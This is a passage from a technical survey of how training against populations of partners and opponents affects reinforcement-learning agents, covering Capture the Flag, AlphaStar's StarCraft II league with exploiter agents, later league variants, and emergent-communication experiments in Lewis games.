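Two professional games testers then tried to find weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. They could talk freely and play as many games as they liked. On a single complex map that the agents had not trained on, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their own runs to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice.

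The agents were equally unfamiliar with the single map and the changing ones, so the difference probably came from what the testers could learn. On the single map, they could learn the agents' routes in one game and use that knowledge in the next. Changing the map took away that advantage, but the agents may have been just as predictable on every new map. The test also depended on two people's ingenuity, and a trained adversary might have found more weaknesses, as one did with KataGo.

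### Faster reactions and better aim

The agents had physical advantages over people. When a new opponent came into view, they took 258 milliseconds on average to try to tag it, while humans took 559. The agents' tags hit 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans. People had a sharper image and finer controls, and did better at long range. They made 17% of their tags from more than five map units away, compared with 0.5% for the agents.

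To find out how much aim mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues discarded some of the agents' successful tags without retraining the agents. At their normal accuracy, the agents won essentially every game against a team of medium-strength scripted bots. With their accuracy cut to 40%, slightly below the human level, they still won 90%, which was better than humans managed against the same bots. Delaying their successful tags did not affect their win rate up to an average of 375 milliseconds, but at 448 milliseconds it fell to 85%. Humans took 627 milliseconds on the same measure, so the test did not slow the agents to human speed.

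For the 2019 update, the researchers trained new agents that saw the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players won 21% of games against them, intermediate players 12%, and people trying to exploit them 30%. These agents tagged opponents about as often as humans did but did more with the flags, so quick reactions and good aim helped the original agents but do not fully explain their success.

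### What the comparisons with self-play separate

The researchers also trained simpler agents, each lacking some part of the full method. Self-play agents played only in games where all four players were copies of the same agent. One version received a reward based only on whether it won or lost, and the other received Quake's standard points, which include 6 for capturing a flag and 1 for picking one up. According to the 2019 update, the full agent's rating reached nearly 1600. The self-play agent trained on points peaked below 1300, the rating of strong humans, and the one trained only on wins and losses stayed near 500, the rating of an agent that acts at random.

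The full agent and the self-play agent with points had different partners, rewards, learning settings and neural networks. The full agent's network had two parts running at different speeds and an external memory, which helped the agent remember the map and plan sequences of actions. Comparisons with two intermediate agents can separate the effects of some of these differences. The table includes their scores in *fetch*, a version without opponents in which two copies of the same agent collect flags on unfamiliar maps. None of these agents had trained on fetch.

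| Agent | Training partners | Reward | Settings tuned during training | Network | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with points | Its own copies | Standard points | No | Simple | 9 |
| Population with points | The population | Standard points | Yes | Simple | 14 |
| Population with learned rewards | The population | Learned | Yes | Simple | 23 |
| Full agent | The population | Learned | Yes | Two speeds, with memory | 37 |

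Separate comparisons isolate the effects of learned rewards and the more complex network, which together account for 23 of the 28 extra flags that the full agent collected. The remaining five came with the move from self-play to a population. That move gave the agent new partners, but the system also began tuning its learning settings and replacing weak agents with copies of strong ones. Any of these changes could have produced the gain.

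Fetch is also a poor test of partner variety, because an agent's teammate in fetch is its own copy, the same partner that a self-play agent has trained with. The main ratings are more relevant because they come from games in which the system drew all the players at random from the agents under test. A self-play agent could therefore have an unfamiliar teammate, and its low rating might reflect weak play, poor coordination or both.

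Jaderberg and colleagues do not report two training runs that would have helped to isolate the effect of partners. In the first, each of the 30 agents would play only with and against copies of itself, while the system still tuned and replaced agents as before. In the second, the 30 agents would play one another, but with fixed settings and no replacement.

All the agents in the comparison trained on varied maps, so map variety alone cannot explain why the full agent outperformed self-play. It may still be the main reason the agents could play on maps they had never seen, but the researchers did not test this by training an agent on a single map. Varied maps may also have made the partners' behaviour more varied, since even the same teammate has to take a different route through a new maze. Later experiments with a gridworld version of Capture the Flag varied population size and levels separately.

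### Keeping thirty agents different

Jaderberg and colleagues say that one limitation of their method is that diversity in the population is difficult to maintain. They analysed how behaviour changed during training and how it differed between types of agent, but did not measure how differently the 30 agents played at any one time.

Population-based training reduces variety, because each replacement removes one policy and duplicates another. The random changes to the copy are small. If each of the 13 reward weights has an independent 5% chance of changing, about half of all copies inherit all 13 unchanged. In those cases, the two agents diverge only as they learn from different games.

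Ratings can also lead the system to discard a useful opponent, as a rock-paper-scissors example shows. Suppose that 15 of 30 agents always play rock, 10 play paper and 5 play scissors. Paper players get the highest rating because half the agents play rock. When the system compares a scissors player with a paper player, the paper player has the higher rating, even though scissors wins every game between them. The scissors player may then become another paper player, leaving the population with fewer of the only opponents that can beat paper. Capture the Flag is probably much less cyclic than this, but the researchers mention the "greedy" nature of population-based training as another limitation.

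The population also included no earlier checkpoints of its agents, so old habits could disappear from it. Following a teammate who was carrying the flag became common about midway through training and then mostly disappeared. The agents behaved most like human players after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. By the end, they were therefore practising with partners that played less like people than their earlier partners had.

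*Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a way to keep a population varied by design. Its reviewers found the first results positive but noted that the experiments did not test the parts of the method separately. Competition may have helped preserve some variety in Capture the Flag, since an agent can gain by playing in ways its opponents do not expect. Agents trained as a population in Overcooked, a purely cooperative game, lacked that incentive and did badly with human partners.

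## StarCraft II: a league with agents trained to find weaknesses

The Capture the Flag population kept no earlier checkpoints, and all its agents trained to win as many games as possible. For the strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind built a larger population, called a *league*. It contained hundreds of frozen checkpoints and a new kind of agent, the *exploiter*, which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The resulting program, AlphaStar, reached the highest rank of human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of the system with and without its main parts, so the effect of the exploiters is easier to isolate than that of partners in Capture the Flag.

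### The game and the human starting point

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, construct buildings and train an army, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Players see only the areas near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is doing. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes, and at each step an agent has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions.

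Every type of army does well against some types and badly against others, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (2019) explains how this can narrow an agent's play. The agent concentrates on strategies that are easier to improve, and the ones it neglects look weaker and weaker because it has stopped practising them.

The researchers therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded human games by players in the top 22%. From each recording, they also extracted a summary of the player's strategy, written *z*, which lists the first 20 units and buildings in order and notes what else appeared during the game. Later in training, they often gave the main agents a randomly chosen *z* and rewarded them for following it. They also penalised the agents whenever their choices differed from those of the imitation agent.

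### Three kinds of agent

Twelve agents trained at the same time for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, and all started as copies of the imitation agent. The system kept adding frozen copies of these agents to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Current main agents and frozen players from the whole league | Main agents, mostly the current ones | Frozen players from the whole league |
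| When a frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset to the imitation agent | Never | After every frozen copy | After a frozen copy, with a 25% chance |

At AlphaStar's training speed, two billion steps took about 11 hours. The main agents played 35% of their games against one another and 50% against the whole league. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and against old main agents that the current ones could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, the main agents played one another instead.

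A main exploiter can succeed with a single trick that beats the main agents, even if the trick would fail against every other player. If it wins less than a fifth of its games against the current main agents, it plays some games against their older copies, so that it has some winnable games to learn from. A league exploiter looks for a strategy that no player in the league can beat. That strategy may have obvious weaknesses, because no main exploiter trains against the league exploiter.

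The resets return exploiters to human-like play, so they may find a different weakness next time. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to play well against everyone.

### Giving more games to harder opponents

In *fictitious self-play*, an agent trains against all past players with equal probability. An agent with hundreds of past opponents beats most of them almost every time, however, and learns little from doing so. Vinyals and colleagues introduced *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which chooses opponent *B* with probability

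$$\Pr(B)=\frac{f(w_B)}{\sum_{C} f(w_C)},$$

where *w*ᴮ is the agent's win rate against *B* and the sum covers all the candidates. The usual weight is *f*(*w*) = (1 − *w*)ᵖ, which is zero for an opponent that always loses. A larger *p* concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use *f*(*w*) = *w*(1 − *w*) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength.

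Suppose an agent beats its three past opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With *p* = 2, the opponents' weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by this total gives the second row of the table.

| Weight | Beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% of the time | Beaten 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% of games | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − *w*)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
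| *w*(1 − *w*) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The difference matters most when a pool contains one rare but dangerous opponent. Suppose an agent has 100 past players to face. It beats 99 of them in 99% of games, but the last is an exploiter that beats it in 80%. The agent still wins 98% of its games on average, so the weakness barely shows in its overall record. With equal weights, it would meet the exploiter in one game out of 100. With the squared weight, it would meet the exploiter in about 98 out of 100 until it learned to do better. The rule therefore pushes the agent to improve its worst result more than its average.

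### What the exploiters added

The researchers ran smaller experiments to measure the effect of each kind of agent, using one map with Protoss playing Protoss. Training lasted 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of the full run. The Elo ratings come from games against 57 test agents: 17 that followed particular human strategies, plus 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full league.

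| Agents in the league | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

The total gain of 284 points on the researchers' rating scale means winning roughly 70% of games against the lower-rated agent. *Relative population performance* is one population's expected win rate against another when each uses the mixture of its members that does best against the other's mixture. A low figure means that the second population can exploit even the first's best mixture.

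Both measures improved with each new kind of opponent, while the main agents' learning method stayed the same. This is stronger evidence that varied opponents help than the Dota 2 or Capture the Flag experiments, but the comparison has weaknesses. The test agents included 20 league exploiters, and only the third league had trained with that kind of opponent. The population measure also favours a league with more kinds of agent to choose from. In the full league, every learning agent had its own processors, so if the smaller experiments worked the same way, the leagues with exploiters also used more computing power in total.

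### Strength and forgetting

A second set of experiments used no exploiters and varied only how the main agents chose their opponents. To measure forgetting, Vinyals and colleagues found each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally (fictitious self-play) | 1143 | 69% |
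| Past players, prioritised | 1273 | 70% |
| Current agents only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised past players | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent, but on average at least one of its own earlier versions beat it more often than not. Agents that trained only against past players stayed good at beating earlier versions but were much weaker overall after the same amount of training. Mixing the two methods combined their advantages, though the resulting Elo rating was only 21 points higher than with self-play alone. That small difference understates the value of past opponents, which in this setup mainly protected old skills. The large gain in strength came from adding exploiters.

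### How much came from human games

The same researchers also removed AlphaStar's uses of human games, again without exploiters.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitation agent | 1400 |
| The same, with rewards for following a human strategy *z* | 1540 |

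Trained without human games, the agent was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which scored 418. The agent's score was low because it lacked basic skill as well as variety. Trial and error is unlikely to produce the long sequence of steps that a useful strategy needs.

The last two rows show more about variety. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation when the agent was free to abandon human play. Penalising departures from human play added another 380. Rewarding the agent for following randomly chosen human strategies, which varies what it practises, added 140 more. In the separate test of the league, main exploiters added 153 points and league exploiters 131. Much of the variety in AlphaStar's league therefore came from people. Some later agents for cooperative games and for Diplomacy, a game with many players, also rely on human data.

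### Tests against people and held-out agents

AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service. It saw the map through a movable camera, as human players do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The final agents each played 30 games. The Protoss agent won 25 and reached a rating of 6,275, the Terran agent won 18 and reached 6,048, and the Zerg agent won 18 and reached 5,835. These ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players. The imitation agents had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players.

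The human opponents were new to AlphaStar, which had imitated human games but had never played a person during training. They also had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that the test did not measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. Professional testers eventually beat the Capture the Flag agents that way.

The researchers also tested the main agents against 17 held-out *validation agents*. Each followed one human strategy, such as an early attack with flying units or a *cannon rush*, in which a player builds defensive cannons beside the opponent's base. According to the main text, AlphaStar did better against them as training went on. A graph caption in the authors' version of the paper appears to contradict this, stating that the proportion of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games increased steadily. But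 the caption also presents the increase as a sign of AlphaStar's robustness, which makes sense only if the graph counts the validation agents that lost, so the caption probably has winners and losers the wrong way round.

Even with that correction, the test is only a partial check of how well AlphaStar handles new strategies, because the validation agents, though new to AlphaStar, followed the kind of human build order it had been rewarded for practising.

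### The spinning-top account

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer an explanation of why some games need a large pool of opponents. They picture a game's strategies arranged as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to lose to everybody and few ways to play extremely well. The middle is wide because it contains many styles of play, each good against some of the others.

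They prove that this middle part can be enormous. Suppose that both players can make a series of free moves before the game is decided, and that each uses these moves as a code to announce its strategy. The players then look up in a table which strategy should win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. If each player can send *n* bits, at least 2ⁿ strategies can take part. In Go, *n* is at least 1,000, and in ten minutes of StarCraft it is at least 36,000. People are unlikely to play like this, but the proof shows how many weak strategies a learning program could cycle through.

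A small example shows how a pool helps. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat the other three but was hard to find. Each new agent must beat everything in the pool. With only one agent in the pool, training can keep cycling through the three ordinary moves. If the pool contains all three, none of them can beat the whole pool, so a new agent must find the fourth move.

Czarnecki and colleagues generalise this to games with layers, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one and cycles occur only within layers. A pool as large as the widest layer guarantees progress. Once the pool is past that layer, a smaller pool is enough. This may partly explain why human games were so valuable to AlphaStar, since an agent that starts by imitating good players can skip much of the widest part of this structure.

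To test the idea, the researchers collected about 1,000 computer players for each of several small games, including Connect Four and Go on a tiny board. They then simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a pool with the weakest player that could beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled through strategies, but pools above a critical size, which depended on the game, reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. This did not hold for artificial games with a different structure, since no pool was large enough in a purely cyclic game and a single player was enough in a purely transitive one.

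In AlphaStar's league, as expected, trios of players were more likely to beat each other in a circle if they included an exploiter. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 of these cycles with at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. There were more exploiters than main agents, but this does not explain the difference, because about one in 40 of the possible trios with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 of the trios without one.

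However, the league is a biased sample of StarCraft strategies. Its early players look as if they were trying to lose, because later players trained to beat them and the early ones never had a chance to respond. Human games are more independent evidence. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most cycles at middling skill. But the amateur-level adversary that beat KataGo shows that the layers in real games are not perfectly separate.

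A newer study, *GARIP* (2026), supports the link between cycles and the need for past opponents. It describes a form of self-play that uses a running average of the agent's past as a moving reference. In experiments with board games, the reference made agents harder to exploit in games where ordinary self-play cycled, but not in a game where self-play did not cycle.

### A league with little variety

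Exploiters add variety only if they find different strategies. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, rebuilt AlphaStar's league at the Chinese company Tencent, with a system that processed training data about 50 times more slowly than AlphaStar's. Their agents played only Zerg against Zerg on a single map. During a five-day run with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, almost all the agents settled on the same five types of unit and gradually stopped using others. An earlier 20-day run with a different neural network gave similar results.

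The main agent improved continuously, while each exploiter had only a short time to catch up after a reset. With less computing power, most exploiters never became strong enough to threaten the main agent. The choice of race may also have mattered. Han and colleagues examined AlphaStar's public games and found that its Zerg agent, too, used only four types of unit against other Zerg players, but more types against Terran and Protoss. Some of the variety in DeepMind's league may therefore have come from training all three races together.

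The Tencent team gave its exploiters more varied starting points. It trained six imitation agents, each on human games featuring a different unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from these agents. Other exploiters continued from earlier ones that had done well. The new league used many more types of unit. Its main agent beat two highly ranked human players 5–0 and 4–1, and chose different armies for different opponents. The researchers compared the units built in the two leagues but did not test whether the extra variety made the main agent better against held-out opponents.

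They also saw a drawback of concentrating on the hardest opponents. One strong exploiter would block the entrance to its own base and then attack from the air. The main agent learned to respond to this exploiter by building defences against aircraft, and for a time it did so whenever any opponent blocked its entrance, even if the agent had seen no aircraft.

Han and colleagues dropped league exploiters. They suspected that the main agent would have gained about as much from the same number of extra games against its own past versions. DeepMind's comparison does not rule this out, and neither team ran an experiment to test it.

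### Exploiters with an assigned strategy

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), another Tencent team, point out that despite AlphaStar's good record on Battle.net, Grandmaster players easily beat it in some of the published games with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. DeepMind's validation agents had included a cannon rush, so testing an agent against a program that uses a strategy does not guarantee success against a skilled person using it.

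AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training continued, and Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind took this as a sign that the main agents had become robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in their own smaller copy of the league, but concluded that the exploiters had become worse at finding weaknesses, because an unrestricted search through all possible strategies rarely finds one that beats a strong main agent.

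Their program, ROA-Star, therefore gives most exploiters a strategy to follow, drawn from a set of 193 human examples. At each reset, an exploiter has a 50% chance of receiving a strategy that the main agent has not yet learned to carry out properly. It has a 30% chance of starting as a copy of the main agent and refining one of the main agent's most successful strategies. In the remaining 20% of cases, it searches freely, as in AlphaStar. ROA-Star also learns to predict what the opponent is building out of sight, and it receives a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

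The researchers trained five versions for five days with the same computing power and had their main agents play one another. The table gives each version's win rate against its hardest opponent.

| Version | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With randomly chosen strategies for exploiters | 12% |
| With prediction and scouting | 19% |
| With selected strategies for exploiters | 21% |
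| ROA-Star, with selected strategies, prediction and scouting | 50% |

Assigning strategies at random doubled the worst-case win rate, and choosing them deliberately raised it further. Prediction and scouting helped about as much as the better exploiters, and combining them with those exploiters helped far more than either change alone. This is probably because an agent, like the copying agent in the corridor, can use its experience with many opponents only if it can tell which kind it is facing.

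After ten days, the AlphaStar copy won 70% of its games on average against all the players from both leagues, and ROA-Star won 84%. Against their toughest opponents, the copy won 1% and ROA-Star won 44%. The comparison somewhat favours ROA-Star, because the opponents included exploiters from its own league, which it had already met and the copy had not. The copy had far less training than DeepMind's original AlphaStar, so its 1% is not an estimate of how the original would do.

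ROA-Star then trained for 50 days and played 20 games against each of three professionals, who could watch recordings between games to look for weaknesses. It led all three early on, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. It finished with 12 wins and 8 losses against one and tied 10–10 with the other two. All these games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, so they give little evidence of how the program would handle other races or maps.

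### Newer leagues

In other games, trained opponents still beat league agents. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark based on fighting games, includes a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers froze the highest-rated agent from a fighting-game league and trained a new exploiter against it. The exploiter won about 94% of the time from either side. The study concludes that league training can make agents more robust than single-player training does, but this agent was still highly vulnerable.

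Strong StarCraft II programs no longer require a league. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had AI coding agents write programs that play the game on their own. GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs to beat the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats, and they won 16, 12 and 5 of 16 games on unfamiliar maps. The best of them also won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. Programs the model developed against an easier level won almost every game at that level, but at most one in six against the hardest opponent. The researchers did not test the programs against people or agents trained to find their weaknesses.

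The most direct new evidence on the choice of opponents comes from Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents in ten runs and varied, among other things, how often they played fixed outside opponents instead of copies of themselves. Agents that kept playing the fixed opponents did best against all four outside test opponents: a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. Against the other trained agents, however, their average rank was 17.7 out of 20. Because the number of games was limited, more practice against one kind of opponent probably meant less against another.

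The ranking also depended on how wins were counted. In a tournament of 50 agents, the agent that won the most games came eighth by the number of opponents it beat. Among the top 20, 15% of all trios formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses decided every pairing.

Ananda Kumar also varied the teachers that the agents imitated before playing one another. Agents that copied six checkpoints of a single learning algorithm ended up stronger than agents that copied five different algorithms and a rule-based program. The varied group included at least one poor teacher, which won only 63% of its games against random play, so the result may reflect the teachers' quality as much as their variety.

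## Invented languages: populations of speakers and listeners

A strong StarCraft II agent can beat an opponent it has never met, but skill at communicating is harder to carry over to a new partner, because a listener can understand a speaker only if both use the same code. In research on *emergent communication*, agents start with meaningless symbols and learn to use them by playing a cooperative game. The resulting codes are pure conventions, since almost any assignment of symbols to meanings works if both partners share it. Human languages tend to be more regular in larger communities, so researchers expected larger populations of agents to invent better codes. Adding agents usually helped little by itself, but some changes to how the agents trained made a large difference.

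### The Lewis game

Most of these experiments use a version of the *Lewis game*, named after the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote about such games in his 1969 book *Convention*. A speaker sees an object and sends a message. The listener sees the message and must either reconstruct the object's attributes or pick the object out of a set of candidates. Both agents get a reward if the listener is right.

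Suppose there are four objects and four symbols. There are 24 ways to give each object its own symbol, and a speaker and listener that train together can score 100% with any of them. A pair from another run will probably settle on a different one. If a speaker from one run plays with a listener from the other, the listener identifies one object in four on average, which is no better than guessing. Longer messages allow far more possible codes.

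### New objects, new partners and new learners

Researchers can test an invented code by showing a trained pair objects that were not in its training set, by matching a speaker with a listener it has never played with, or by freezing a speaker and measuring how quickly an untrained listener learns its code. Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on the others. Two agents with a private code may describe new objects to each other perfectly, even though no other agent understands them.

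New objects are easier to describe in a *compositional* code, where parts of the message stand for parts of the meaning. The usual measure of this is *topographic similarity*, which checks whether similar objects have similar messages. For every pair of objects *v* and *v′*, the researcher calculates the share of attributes that differ, *D*(*v*, *v′*). The distance between their messages, *E*(*m*, *m′*), is the number of symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances:

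$$\text{topographic similarity}=\operatorname{corr}_{\text{rank}}\big(D(v,v'),\;E(m,m')\big).$$

Here are two codes for the same four objects.

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ax | ax |
| Red square | ay | ay |
| Blue circle | bx | by |
| Blue square | by | bx |

The four objects form six pairs. Four pairs share a colour or a shape, and the other two (red circle with blue square, and red square with blue circle) share neither. In code A, the messages differ in one letter when the objects share an attribute and in both letters when they share nothing, so the correlation is 1. In code B, the messages for the red circle and the blue square differ in only one letter, even though the objects share nothing, while the messages for the two circles differ in both. The correlation is −0.5. Of the 24 ways to assign these four messages, 8 give a correlation of 1 and 16 give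 −0.5, so a random assignment averages 0.

A pair can score perfectly in training with either code. But if the blue square was missing from training, agents using code A could still work out its message from *b* for blue and *y* for square. This wouldn't work with code B, where the second letter has no fixed meaning.

A code can have high topographic similarity and still be misunderstood by listeners who did not train on it. If another pair used code A with *a* and *b* swapped, their code would also score 1, but a listener trained on code A would mistake every red object for a blue one. A code also does not need a high score to describe new objects. Galke, Ram and Raviv note in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) that neural networks can generalise well with codes that are not compositional.

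### Larger groups of people

Researchers expected larger populations to help partly because of studies of people. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, asked 144 adults to invent languages in 12 groups of four and 12 groups of eight. The participants typed made-up words to describe 23 scenes of unfamiliar shapes moving in different directions. They worked in pairs, changing partners every round, and took turns describing a scene and picking the partner's scene out of eight. Participants in both kinds of group played equally often, but those in the larger groups played fewer rounds with each partner.

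The larger groups developed more systematic languages, and developed them faster. By the end, their average correlation between differences in meaning and differences in wording was 0.11 higher than that of the small groups. Their members also agreed on vocabulary about as much as members of the small groups did, despite having more people to agree with. Some small groups never developed a grammar and kept a separate label for each scene that could not be broken into meaningful parts.

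Raviv and colleagues tested two possible causes. Members of larger groups encountered more labels for the same scene and had less history with each partner. When the analysis included both, only the variety of labels clearly predicted how much structure a language gained in the next round. The researchers connect this with evidence that people memorise variants when there are few and look for a general rule when there are too many to remember. Every participant eventually played with everyone else in the group, so the study did not test whether strangers could understand the languages.

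### Early experiments with neural networks

In *Shaping representation through communication*, Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in networks that exchange lists of numbers instead of words. A speaker compressed an image into a short list, and a listener tried to redraw the image from it. Each step paired a random speaker with a random listener from communities of up to 32 speakers and 32 listeners.

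Larger communities redrew the images less accurately, but their codes contained slightly more information about what kind of thing each image showed. The researchers compared the communities with collections of pairs that had trained separately, so the benefit did not come simply from having more networks. The benefit mostly grew with community size when the images were handwritten digits, but when they were small photographs, it stopped growing at two to four speakers and listeners.

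The experiment also showed that networks can avoid agreeing on a shared code if each speaker's messages are identifiable, because a listener can then learn a separate way of reading each speaker. Tieleman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell which speaker had produced a given list of numbers. For the photographs, it was right every time, even with 16 speakers, when guessing would be right 6% of the time. For the digits, its accuracy fell from 84% with two speakers to 9% with 16. They added a penalty to discourage speakers from producing identifiable messages.

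Other results from the same year were mixed. Fitzgerald (2019) reported in *To Populate Is To Regulate* that, in preliminary experiments, populations invented more general codes than a single pair. But Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) say in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* that Fitzgerald found no clear relationship with population size. They add that Cogswell and colleagues saw slightly more compositional codes in larger populations, but only in a few settings. Graesser and colleagues found no link between population size and how fast agents learned, how often they succeeded or how well they understood one another.

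### Population size and differences in learning speed

Rita and colleagues suspected that the populations in these experiments were too uniform. The agents had the same design and learned in the same way, differing only in their random starting settings. To test this idea, the researchers used objects with four attributes, each with four possible values, and set aside a fifth of the 256 combinations for testing. Messages could be up to ten symbols long. The populations ranged from two speakers and two listeners to 20 of each, paired at random during training.

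In one set of experiments, all agents learned at the same speed. In another, each agent had its own fixed probability of learning from a game, drawn at random before training. The table shows how four measures of the code correlated with population size.

| Measure | Identical learning speeds | Varied learning speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between different speakers' messages | −0.44 | 0.55 |
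| Consistency of each speaker's message for an object | −0.52 | 0.24 |
| Topographic similarity | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on new objects | −0.14 | −0.04 |

When all agents learned at the same speed, no measure improved as the population grew. When their speeds varied, the first three measures improved, and topographic similarity rose by 22% on average between the smallest and largest populations. Results also differed less from run to run. Accuracy on new objects hardly changed, so the more structured codes did not noticeably help agents describe them. When the researchers halved the spread of learning speeds (on a logarithmic scale), the gain in topographic similarity was very small.

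An earlier experiment suggests why varied speeds helped. The researchers took two speakers and two listeners and changed only the ratio between the speakers' learning speed and the listeners'. All four measures improved when speakers learned much faster than listeners. Changing everyone's speed together had little effect.

Their explanation starts with the opposite case, in which listeners learn much faster than speakers. A fast listener soon masters any code that gives each object a different message. The speaker then gets the full reward and has no reason to change, so even a very disorderly code can survive. A slow listener barely changes while the speaker learns, so the speaker does best by using the few messages the listener already interprets correctly. Two fast speakers with the same slow listeners will therefore tend to choose the same messages. The researchers also suggest that these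 speakers develop compositional codes because slow listeners can learn them more easily.

A large, varied population is more likely to include a very slow listener. If one listener in ten is very slow, a group of two has a 19% chance of including at least one, and a group of 20 has an 88% chance. Rita and colleagues propose that these slow listeners act as bottlenecks, forcing all the speakers to be more orderly.

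The gain therefore seems to come more from a particular imbalance between speakers and listeners than from variety in general. The varied populations never did better than the best of the smallest populations, where the researchers set the speed ratio directly. Having more listeners than speakers may have a similar effect, because each speaker then plays and learns more often than each listener.

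Another kind of difference between agents may help communication begin. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which agents start by using signals at random. This random state persists if every group uses signals in the same way, but if the groups differ enough, a large, well-connected society can start to communicate without any feedback on whether messages succeed.

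### Larger populations describing real images

Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, used photographs instead of simple attributes. Their listeners had to pick the right image out of 1,024. The researchers trained populations of 1, 10 and 50 pairs on a collection of celebrity faces and on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object.

The baseline was a demanding one, the best of ten pairs trained separately. Training ten pairs together takes about as much computing power as training them separately, so a population is worthwhile only if it beats the best separate pair. The table gives accuracy on new images.

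| Training | Faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| Best of those ten pairs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs together | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs together | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 10 pairs with imitation | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| 50 pairs with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |
| 50 pairs with imitation and voting | 93.1% | 96.9% |

Ordinary populations gained little or nothing over the best single pair. Making the task harder had a much larger effect. On ImageNet, single pairs trained with 64 candidates per game scored 87% when later choosing among 1,024, while pairs trained with 1,024 scored 96%.

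Populations did better when the agents learned from one another. In the imitation method, the system regularly drew a few speakers at random, and the others in the draw copied the messages of the one with the best recent record. In voting, the listeners combined their guesses at test time. Together these methods beat the best single pair on faces, but not on ImageNet. The comparison for 50 pairs is less strict because the best single pair was chosen from only ten. Imitation makes speakers more alike, so its success is not evidence that varied partners helped. The agents gained from copying a strong member of the group, as in the Capture the Flag population.

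Chaabouni and colleagues also froze trained speakers and trained new listeners on their messages. With images of faces, the new listeners learned to pick out images better from speakers trained in populations, but they learned better from populations of ten pairs than from populations of 50. With ImageNet, training speakers in ordinary populations didn't help new listeners.

The same paper casts doubt on two common ways of judging a code. Topographic similarity did not predict how well pairs handled new images, with correlations below 0.1 when the researchers measured distances between the images themselves. How well new listeners learned the code predicted this much better, with correlations above 0.9. Accuracy on familiar kinds of image could also be misleading. Two pairs whose ImageNet scores differed by only 0.23 percentage points scored 28% and 68% when the researchers tested them on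 faces without further training.

### Listeners that learn every speaker's code

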